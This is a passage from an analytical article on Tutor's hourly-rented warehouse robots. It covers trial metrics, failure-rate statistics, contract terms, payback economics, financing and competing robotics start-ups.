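| Cases per hour | Cases moved ÷ scheduled hours | 3,000 ÷ 8 = 375 |
| Share of scheduled time worked | Minutes working ÷ minutes scheduled | 400 ÷ 480 = 83% |
| Interventions per hour | Times a person had to help ÷ scheduled hours | 16 ÷ 8 = 2 |
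| Misplaced or damaged items | Faulty cases ÷ cases moved | 6 ÷ 3,000 = 0.2% |
| SKU coverage | SKUs handled ÷ SKUs that arrived | 38 ÷ 40 = 95% |

The robot in this example stood idle for 80 minutes: 40 because the line had stopped, 25 while it waited for pallets and 15 because it was stuck. It averaged less than half of the 840 cases an hour implied by Cassie's advertised speed. If Tutor billed all eight hours at $18, each case cost 4.8 cents, compared with 2.1 cents at the advertised speed.

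A robot's average speed is normally somewhat below its peak. Industry Today's *Robotics Drives Productivity and Accuracy at Zenni* describes another supplier's robots, which can pick and bag up to 410 pairs of glasses an hour. With stops for maintenance and new bags, the average can be closer to 350.

The log should record the cause of each idle minute. Gruenstein told Koetsier that Tutor's hardware runs at "really high uptime" but gave no number, and "uptime" can mean several things. If waiting for boxes or pallets counts as uptime, the robot in the example had 97% uptime, even though it worked for only 83% of the shift.

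The count of interventions should include help from remote operators. Nobody in the building would notice that help, so the buyer has to ask Tutor for a log with start and end times. The buyer should also weight SKU coverage by volume. If a robot handles 95% of SKUs but the two it can't handle make up a fifth of all boxes, people still have to do a fifth of the work.

A demonstration video shows none of these figures. Gruenstein told TechFirst that roboticists have tended to count filming a robot "doing the thing once" as success. A robot that fails at one pick in five will still complete ten picks in a row about once in nine attempts, so a flawless run can be filmed simply by trying repeatedly. Koetsier considers SKU coverage a better guard against hype than any video.

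Someone also has to inspect the goods. For *Stow* (2025), people checked the results of 100,000 attempts by a robot that packs items into fabric shelving at a large e-commerce warehouse. They separated attempts that failed harmlessly from those that dropped or damaged something, including goods already on the shelf. They also noted items left hanging out of a bin, which could cause trouble later. The equivalent on a pallet is a box that sits slightly askew and topples in the truck.

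### How many picks are enough?

Suppose a robot fails at a fraction p of its picks, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it completes n picks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A robot that failed more than once in a thousand picks would therefore be unlikely to complete 3,000 without a failure, so after such a run statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.1%.

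Medical researchers apply the same reasoning to side effects that have not appeared in a trial. They call it the rule of three, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of picks without a failure

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. In effect, the 3 becomes about 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

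| Failure rate to rule out | Flawless picks needed | Time at 840 cases an hour | Failures in an eight-hour shift at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 300 | 21 minutes | 67 |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 3.6 hours | 7 |
| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | 36 hours | 0.7 |

A robot that passes the 3,000-pick test could still fail about seven times a shift. Seven stoppages hardly matter if a remote operator clears each one in 20 seconds, but seven dropped boxes of glass jars would be a serious problem. The buyer should therefore set separate limits for stoppages and damage.

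Requiring a flawless run is a poor test because good robots often fail it. A robot that fails once in 5,000 picks has only a 55% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. A longer test can allow up to five failures in 10,500 picks and still support the same upper limit on the failure rate, about 0.1%. The same robot would have a 98% chance of passing. At 375 cases an hour, the longer test takes 28 hours, or three and a half shifts.

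When a study finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Someone buying a robot should also ask how varied the boxes in its test were. Success with 3,000 identical sturdy boxes is a poor guide to how the robot will handle the other 39 products. Even when the test uses the normal mix of products, one that makes up one box in 2,000 has a 22% chance of not appearing in 3,000 boxes.

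### Running the trial

The trial starts with a baseline, measured before the robot arrives. Gruenstein told Automated Warehouse that Tutor's robots are often a site's first source of live production data, where the alternative was "a guy walking by with a clipboard once a day". A buyer without live data can measure the current line in the same five ways while waiting for delivery. Otherwise the only detailed figures will come from the supplier's software. The baseline should include human errors, so that the buyer doesn't reject a robot for dropping boxes as often as the staff do.

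Next, the buyer writes down what counts as a pass. The snack packer might keep the robot if it moves at least 95% as many cases an hour as the staff did, damages or misplaces no more than one in a thousand, and takes up no more than ten minutes of staff time an hour. Those minutes should include moving any boxes the robot can't handle. At $18 an hour, a robot that only just passed would cost about $24, including staff time, to do the work an employee does in an hour for $28, a saving of 15%.

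Setting the rule in advance is important because, after weeks of preparation, a manager will be tempted to excuse a disappointing result, and a supplier can always promise that the next update will fix it.

A two-week trial on one shift gives ten shifts, which could go as follows:

1. Two shifts for settling in, which don't count toward the result.
2. Three shifts with ordinary products at the line's normal pace.
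3. Two shifts with awkward products, such as the heaviest boxes, crushed corners, shiny lids and skewed pallets.
4. One shift at night or on a weekend, if the site works then, because the light and the remote operators on duty may be different.
5. One shift with a change of packaging that Tutor hasn't seen in advance.
6. One shift with an internet outage.

Results for ordinary and awkward products belong in separate columns. The robot in *Stow* succeeded more often when it placed items into free space than when it had to push other goods aside, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

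The packaging-change test should measure how long the robot takes to reach full speed after the first new box arrives. The supplier promises in Packaging World that line workers can switch a robot to a new SKU on their own, but Productiv still needed a day to program one. Productiv's work may be harder, but a site with several new products a week needs to know whether its line workers can make the switch themselves or whether each product will take a day of programming.

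Disconnecting the robot for 15 minutes will show whether it stops safely while holding a box, whether it can keep handling easy boxes, and how long it takes to recover. The buyer should get Tutor's agreement before the test and keep people well clear of the robot during it.

Tutor has been sending updates every two weeks, so one will probably arrive during the trial. The log should record when it arrives so that the buyer can compare the shifts before and after. If the hardware changes, the buyer should run a new trial. Productiv's results are weaker evidence about the current Cassie because Baker reported them in May, before Tutor launched the second-generation robots that Dotson described in September.

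Many faults leave a recognizable pattern in the log:

| Fault | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Worn suction cups | Drops increase over several days, starting with the heaviest boxes |
| Dirty camera lens | Interventions increase during a shift and fall after cleaning |
| Unfamiliar packaging | Interventions jump after a product change, then decline |
| Too few remote operators | The number of interventions is steady, but each takes longer |
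| People walking through the safety zones | Cases per hour fall without extra interventions |
| Faulty software update | Several robots get worse on the same day |
| Unstable stacking | Results at the station look good, but boxes arrive damaged |
| Slow line upstream | The robot waits for boxes and rarely needs help |

### What to settle in the contract

Tutor offers what Gruenstein calls a "no contract" or "no commitment" model, but a company that puts a one-ton machine into someone else's factory will presumably want written terms. The right to leave after any month protects the customer fairly well against a slow robot, but much less against an injury, a leak of camera footage or Tutor ending the service first. A customer with limited bargaining power should therefore focus on the terms that cover those three risks.

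**Billed hours.** The contract should specify whether Tutor charges for hours scheduled, hours available or hours spent moving boxes, and whose log will be used to settle disputes. In the example shift, the 80 idle minutes cost $24 at $18 an hour, or $6,000 a year per robot over 250 shifts. A reasonable compromise is for the customer to pay for idle time when its own line stops, but not when the robot is stuck or broken.

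An average response time is not enough, because an average of ten seconds can include an occasional wait of ten minutes. A customer might ask for operators to answer 95% of calls within 30 seconds, and for a technician to arrive by the next working day if nobody can fix the robot remotely. Justin Altman, the operations manager at Y International, says that Tutor's staff answer the phone immediately and have "direct sight into each problem". If that is usual, Tutor should be willing to put it in the contract. A refund of the robot's fee is little compensation when a whole crew stands idle, so repeated failures should bring a larger credit.

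If a remote operator in another country moves a robot arm that hurts someone, the customer, Tutor and the operator's employer could all dispute who was at fault. American workers' compensation law generally stops employees from suing their own employer over an injury, but they can usually still sue the company that made or controlled the robot. If the customer promised in the contract to cover that company's losses (an indemnity), the company may then try to recover the money from the customer.

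Suppliers also often limit their liability to a year's fees. For one Cassie on one shift, that is $28,000 to $36,000, far less than a serious injury could cost. The customer should ask for a higher limit and proof of insurance. The contract should also require Tutor to keep the station's risk assessment and records of whether a person or the model was controlling the robot.

Union Square Ventures writes that every deployment sends data back to software shared by the whole fleet. Camera footage could include workers' faces, customers' addresses on shipping labels or packaging for unreleased products. The contract should state what the cameras record, how long Tutor keeps the footage, who can watch it and whether managers may use it to monitor staff.

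The contract should also say whether Tutor may train its models on the footage. Tutor can delete a recording, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from it, so a customer who objects has to opt out at the start. Most customers probably risk little by sharing pictures of ordinary boxes, and they benefit from what the robots learn at other sites. They should still insist on receiving their own production figures in a usable form, particularly if they had none before.

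Monthly terms may let Tutor raise its price as easily as they let the customer leave. An increase from $14 to $18 an hour would cost the customer $8,000 a year for each robot on one shift. A customer that has stopped recruiting people to stack boxes would find the increase hard to refuse. A contract that fixes the price for a year and requires at least three months' notice of any increase would give the customer time to find an alternative.

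**Withdrawal.** Tutor could fail, be acquired or stop supporting an older robot. Under the arrangement IMPO described in December 2025, customers don't own or maintain the robots, so they could lose the machine as well as the service. A contract can require several months' notice and give the customer an option to buy the robot. It can also have a third party hold a copy of the software and release it if Tutor closes, though the robot would still get stuck without remote operators. The more dependable precaution is to leave enough space at the station for people to stack by hand and to keep a few employees in practice.

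## Judging whether the investment can pay off

A robot that Tutor hires out at $14 an hour could plausibly earn back its cost in one to three years if customers stay and keep it busy. But even if Tutor reaches its target of 1,000 robots by the end of 2027, it will be a fairly small business. Its investors need a much larger fleet, preferably working two or three shifts a day.

### The investors' reasons

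Andreessen Horowitz's case for Tutor is mainly about research. In a statement that Simplify reprints, Raghu Raghuram, a general partner at the firm and former head of the software company VMware, said that putting robots to work is how robotics research overcomes its limitations. He said Tutor starts with what customers' sites demand and works backward to the hardware and the research. He sees continual learning from a growing number of sites as the way to get from specialized robots to general-purpose ones.

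The firm had made nearly the same case for Mind Robotics in March. Wang (2026), in *Investing in Mind Robotics*, described the same kind of data flywheel at the company, which trains its robots in the factories of the electric carmaker Rivian. Rivian's founder, RJ Scaringe, also started Mind. Wang thanked Raghuram for helping with that deal.

In October, however, Andreessen Horowitz co-led a round for a company with nearly the opposite approach. Eka Robotics trains its robots by trial and error in a physics simulator and says it can generate thousands of hours of experience in minutes (Dina, 2026, *Eka Robotics raises $150M for robots that grip by feel*). If that works as well as Eka hopes, data from customers' sites will be worth much less than Raghuram suggests. E14 Fund, one of Tutor's earlier backers, has also invested in Eka. It makes sense for a venture firm to invest in competing methods,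 but that makes Andreessen Horowitz's money weak evidence that Tutor's method is the right one.

In its own case for the investment, Union Square Ventures argues that unique data has become harder to defend in software but easier to defend in robotics, though cheaper sources of training data cast some doubt on that claim. It also expects hourly pricing to bring in mid-sized manufacturers and family businesses that could never automate before.

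The second reason better explains why customers would want the robots than how Tutor would make money from them. A family business that stacks boxes for three hours a day would use a robot for about 750 hours a year and, at $14 an hour, pay about $10,500. Tutor would still have to build, deliver and support a whole robot. Large companies can keep a robot busier, but they bargain harder. Compound, a venture capital firm that has backed robot-rental companies, scores the model three out of five for how much of the value the supplier keeps, because large customers control demand and have more power over the price.

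### Reading the growth figures

Tutor's fleet doubled over the past year while its number of sites almost quadrupled, so the average site now has about half as many robots. For example, if Tutor had 40 robots at 10 sites last year, it would now have 80 robots at about 38 sites. If the original sites kept all their robots, the 28 new ones would average 1.4 each.

The favorable explanation is that new customers are starting with one or two robots and will add more later, which is sensible for cautious buyers on monthly terms. A few large companies may also be trying the robots at many of their sites. Gruenstein told Automated Warehouse that some of Tutor's Fortune 50 customers "have so many different facilities" that they need adaptable robots to have a coherent automation strategy. Some older sites may also have returned robots, while robots placed at new sites kept the loss from showing in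 the total.

Tutor could show which explanation is right by publishing the number of robots at sites it has served for more than a year. Spreading the fleet out probably raises Tutor's costs, because a technician can service four robots in one building much faster than four robots in four states.

Nearly a third of the organizations that received robots in the past year were existing customers. This is encouraging, but hard to interpret without knowing how many customers Tutor had at the start of the year. Suppose 30 organizations received robots and 10 of them were existing customers. If Tutor started with 12 customers, most of them received more robots, but if it started with 40, only a quarter did. An organization that added one robot also counts the same as one that added 50.

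Formic, the robot-rental company in the price comparison above, publishes a more useful figure. It says that 97% of its customers renew, though the outlet that reported this had not verified it (Dina, 2026, *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks*).

When Tutor announced its target of more than 1,000 robots under contract by the end of 2027, it had 14 months to reach it. If the fleet kept doubling every year, Tutor would need about 445 robots now. It probably has far fewer. By the earlier estimate, the fleet had done at most 50 robot-years of work by December 2025. Even if it did all of that work in one year, doubling the fleet since then would bring it to only about 100 robots, and it would have to grow tenfold in 14 months. This estimate could be well off if many robots arrived late in 2025, but Tutor will very likely have to grow faster than it has been to meet the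 target.

Going from 100 robots to 1,000 would mean building about 64 a month. Tutor built roughly 100 Sonny robots for its training site, so that rate is ambitious but not absurd. "Under contract" could also include robots that customers have ordered but Tutor hasn't built, and a contract that the customer can end after any month is a small commitment. A better test would be how many robots had at least 100 billed hours in December 2027.

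### What 1,000 robots would earn

The table multiplies 1,000 robots by Cassie's published prices, again counting a shift as 2,000 hours a year. It assumes every robot works without a break all year, so actual revenue would be lower.

| Hourly price | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | $28 million | $56 million | $84 million |
| $18 | $36 million | $72 million | $108 million |

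How much of this Tutor keeps depends on its costs, which it has not published. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to build and install, and $6 an hour to run, including remote operators, repairs, computing and customer support. The time it takes to recover the cost of the robot is then

payback in hours = cost of the robot ÷ (hourly price − hourly running cost)

At $14 an hour, the robot pays for itself after 6,250 hours, which takes 3.1 years on one shift or about a year on three. At $18 an hour, it takes about 4,170 hours, or 2.1 years on one shift. If the robot costs $100,000, which is quite possible for a one-ton machine with wheels, these times double.

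Tutor could still lose money even if each robot pays for itself. At $14 an hour and one shift a day, 1,000 robots would bring in $16 million a year after running costs. If each robot lasts five years, replacing them would cost $10 million a year. That would leave $6 million for research, the training site, sales and management, enough for about 30 employees at $200,000 each. Tutor already had at least 50 employees a year ago. At $18 an hour and three shifts a day, the same fleet would leave $62 million for these expenses, or somewhat less if harder use wears the robots out sooner.

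The number of shifts the robots work affects Tutor's income more than the hourly price does. Moving the whole fleet from one shift to three at $14 an hour adds $32 million a year after running costs, while raising the price from $14 to $18 on one shift adds $8 million. A large food company with a night shift is therefore worth far more to Tutor than several small firms that stack boxes only in the afternoon.

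Suppose the November round valued Tutor at $300 million, one of the hypothetical valuations used earlier, and the new investors want ten times their money to make up for other investments that fail. If Tutor sold no more shares in later rounds, it would have to become worth $3 billion.

Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) puts the market value of FANUC, the world's largest maker of industrial robots, at about $36 billion, or roughly 6.5 times its annual revenue. At the same ratio, Tutor would need about $460 million of annual revenue to be worth $3 billion. That would take about 16,500 robots working one shift at $14 an hour, or 4,300 working three shifts at $18. For comparison, all American businesses together installed 38,000 robots in 2025.

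Investors don't always value robot companies this soberly. According to Activant Capital, the humanoid robot maker Figure raised money at a $39 billion valuation, more than FANUC was worth, after shipping about 150 robots. Tutor's backers could profit from similar enthusiasm long before the company earns much, but only if someone buys their shares at a price that reflects it.

### When customers leave or robots stand idle

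Because customers can leave after any month, Tutor can't count on the steady hours assumed so far. The next table uses the same $50,000 robot, $14 price and $6 running cost. It also assumes that each move to a new customer costs $3,000 for transport and installation.

| Use of the robot | Hours billed a year | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| Three shifts, no gaps | 6,000 | 1.0 year |
| Three shifts, new customer every 12 months after two idle months | 5,140 | 1.3 years |
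| One shift, no gaps | 2,000 | 3.1 years |
| One shift, new customer every 12 months after two idle months | 1,710 | 4.5 years |
| Toy packer, two shifts for four months, then idle | 1,330 | 6.5 years |
| Family business, three hours a day | 750 | 8.3 years |

Changing customers adds little to the payback time of a busy robot, but almost a year and a half to that of a robot working one shift. The last two robots in the table might wear out or become obsolete before they earn back their cost. The table also slightly understates the payback time for robots that sit idle, because it assumes that running costs stop completely when the robot does.

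Tutor can limit these losses by finding customers with opposite seasons. If a garden-supplies company took the toy packer's robot for four months in spring, also on two shifts, the payback time would halve to about 3.3 years, even with a second move each year. A minimum monthly bill would also help, but it would make the offer less attractive to small customers.

### Paying for the fleet

In the example, Tutor spends $50,000 on a robot and then gets back about $1,300 a month if the robot works one shift, so the faster it grows, the more cash it needs. Building 1,000 robots would cost $50 million, two thirds of the November round, before any spending on models. A fleet of 16,500 would cost $825 million.

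The machines also stay on the supplier's books throughout their working lives, as The Robot Report explained in an older article about Rapid Robotics, which rented robots to factories. Someone has to finance them for that whole time, and the cost depends heavily on who provides the money.

Selling shares requires no repayments, which suits a company with uncertain income, but investors expect a high return for the risk. If they want 30% a year on an average of half the robot's price, the equity costs Tutor $7,500 a year, or $3.75 for each hour worked on one shift. That is nearly half of the $8 Tutor keeps from each hour, and it lengthens the payback time from 3.1 to 5.9 years.

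A loan at 10% would cost $1.25 an hour and lengthen the payback time to only 3.7 years. But lenders want predictable income and collateral they can sell if the borrower stops paying. Tutor's monthly terms provide little predictable income, and a robot that depends on Tutor's software and remote operators isn't very good collateral. A record of customers staying for years would help with both, so Tutor may be able to borrow more cheaply later.

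In a lease, a finance company buys the robot and Tutor pays for it in instalments. Tutor avoids the upfront cost but has to keep paying even if a customer returns the robot. Tutor could also let customers finance the robots themselves, as they in effect do when they buy one outright.

Formic's $50 million round in October combined equity with debt from S2G Investments. Dina notes that the company did not say how much of each it raised. Formic has customers on agreements of up to five years, which are much easier to borrow against than monthly ones.

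The Robot Report describes how Aescape, which makes massage robots, ran into the financing problem. After nine years of research, it kept ownership of its machines and charged customers recurring fees, much like a software subscription. But this meant that a start-up funded by very expensive venture capital had to own and finance a large fleet of robots. The article's advice is to match the source of the money to the business model.

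Rapid Robotics offered a service closer to Tutor's. It rented out a robot for simple machine-tending jobs at $25,000 a year, according to Robotics 24/7's *Rapid Robotics Raises $12M Series A for Rapid Machine Operator*. That comes to $12.50 an hour on one shift, a little below Tutor's lowest price. The company closed in 2025, according to *Rapid Robotics*, a page on the website of Bee Partners, one of the company's investors.

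Start-ups close for many reasons, so Rapid's failure doesn't prove that renting was the cause. But Rapid, like Tutor, had a low price, venture funding and customers short of workers, and it still failed. If its costs had matched those assumed for Tutor, each robot working one shift would have earned $13,000 a year after running costs and taken 3.8 years to pay for itself. Rapid would have lost money on a robot that worked three shifts, because its fee was fixed and running costs of $36,000 would have exceeded it. Tutor's hourly price at least avoids that problem.

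### Rivals with new money

Investors put money into many robot companies in 2026, and Tutor's round was one of the smaller ones.

| Company | Product | How customers pay | Raised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Robots for boxes and single items | By the hour or pick, or purchase | $75 million |
| Formic | Palletizing, packing and other factory robots | Monthly fee | $50 million, partly debt |
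| Ultra Robotics | Two-armed picking and packing robot | Unclear | $62 million, over two rounds |
| Eka Robotics | Robots that grip by touch and sight | Unclear | $150 million |
| Humanoid | Wheeled and walking humanoids | Unclear | $152 million |
| Standard Bots | Robotic arms | Purchase, going by its price guide | $200 million |
| Mind Robotics | Robots for dexterous factory work | Unclear | $900 million, over two rounds |

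Formic competes most directly for Cassie's work. It says it has hundreds of robots in more than 100 facilities, with over 750,000 hours of live production. Tutor had reported only "tens of thousands" of hours by December 2025. Its total must have grown since then, but it is probably still well behind. However, Formic has so far built its robots for specific tasks, which makes frequent product changes harder to handle.

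Ultra's robot is similar to Sonny for handling single items. *Warehouse robot maker Ultra Robotics bags $62M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the robot sorts goods, assembles orders, and packs and labels parcels. Workers roll it into place and plug it into an ordinary socket. Ultra says one robot can process up to 1,000 items a day. If Sonny handled that many in eight hours at $14 an hour, each item would cost about 11 cents. That could be cheap for a robot that also seals and labels the parcel, but expensive for one that only moves an item between bins.

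Eka's funding round valued the company at $1.45 billion. Eka says its robots pick 1,500 objects an hour, compared with about 600 for a person. The company designed its own robot hand, with force sensors that detect when an object is slipping, and its co-founder Pulkit Agrawal says the hardware costs less than $1,000. If these claims prove true in warehouses, Sonny will have a serious competitor in the work that Tutor finds hardest.

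Standard Bots reached a $1 billion valuation in June and said it would account for 10% of industrial robot deployments by the end of the year (Dina, 2026, *Standard Bots raises $200M at $1bn for US robotic arms*). If that means American installations, and they stay near the 2025 level, 10% would be about 3,800 robots a year. The company has not disclosed its sales, so its claim is even harder to check than Tutor's target.

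Humanoid, a London company, has a binding agreement to supply the German manufacturer Schaeffler with 1,000 to 2,000 wheeled robots by 2032 (SiliconANGLE, *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories*, 2026). Tutor hopes to reach 1,000 robots by 2027. Humanoid also claims 34,000 pre-orders (Stanciuc, *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*, 2026), but pre-orders are usually much easier to cancel than a binding agreement.

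The best-funded company in the table is Mind Robotics. It has raised more than $1 billion, nearly nine times as much as Tutor, and is valued at $3.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *RJ Scaringe has raised $12 billion across three startups*. Its first customer is Rivian, as The Robot Report's *Mind Robotics raises $400M to scale AI-powered robots in manufacturing* (2026) notes. Rivian gives it a large factory to learn in, but much less variety than Tutor gets from cereal, cosmetics and toys. Mind Robotics is aiming at assembly-type work, so for now it competes with Tutor more for engineers and investors than for customers.

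### If anyone can buy a good robot model

Simplify lists commoditization among Tutor's risks, meaning that buyers could come to see little difference between suppliers and choose mainly on price. It says general-purpose robotics could erase Tutor's software advantage, leaving the company with thin hardware margins and fewer customers.

Formic shows how that could happen. It is working with Physical Intelligence to adapt that company's foundation models for factory work, using Formic's own production data. If the adapted models perform as well as Tutor's, Formic will have comparable software without paying to develop a foundation model, and other rental companies can do the same. Competition would then push prices down toward the cost of hardware, service and financing. In the earlier example, a price drop from $14 to $10 an hour would halve what Tutor keeps and double the payback time on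 one shift to more than six years.

The usual reply is that a good model is only part of a working robot. Formic's chief executive, Saman Farid, said in a statement quoted by Dina that making a robot capable and getting useful work out of it on a factory floor are separate problems. Wang expects the bottleneck to shift from model intelligence to building machines that act reliably, and argues that companies that develop hardware, software and manufacturing together are hard to copy. A competitor that bought a model would still lack Tutor's customers, remote operators and record of past failures.

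This reply is persuasive, but it supports Formic at least as well as Tutor. If the hard part is installing, servicing and financing robots, a company that rents them out can succeed with someone else's model, and Tutor may be wasting the money it spends on training its own. Tutor's approach pays off best if experience at customers' sites makes its model noticeably better than any it could buy, for example by reducing calls to remote operators from three an hour to one.

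If that doesn't happen, Tutor could still run its robots on a purchased model and keep its customers. It would save much of its research costs and might become a sound rental business, though probably one worth far less than a venture investor hopes for.
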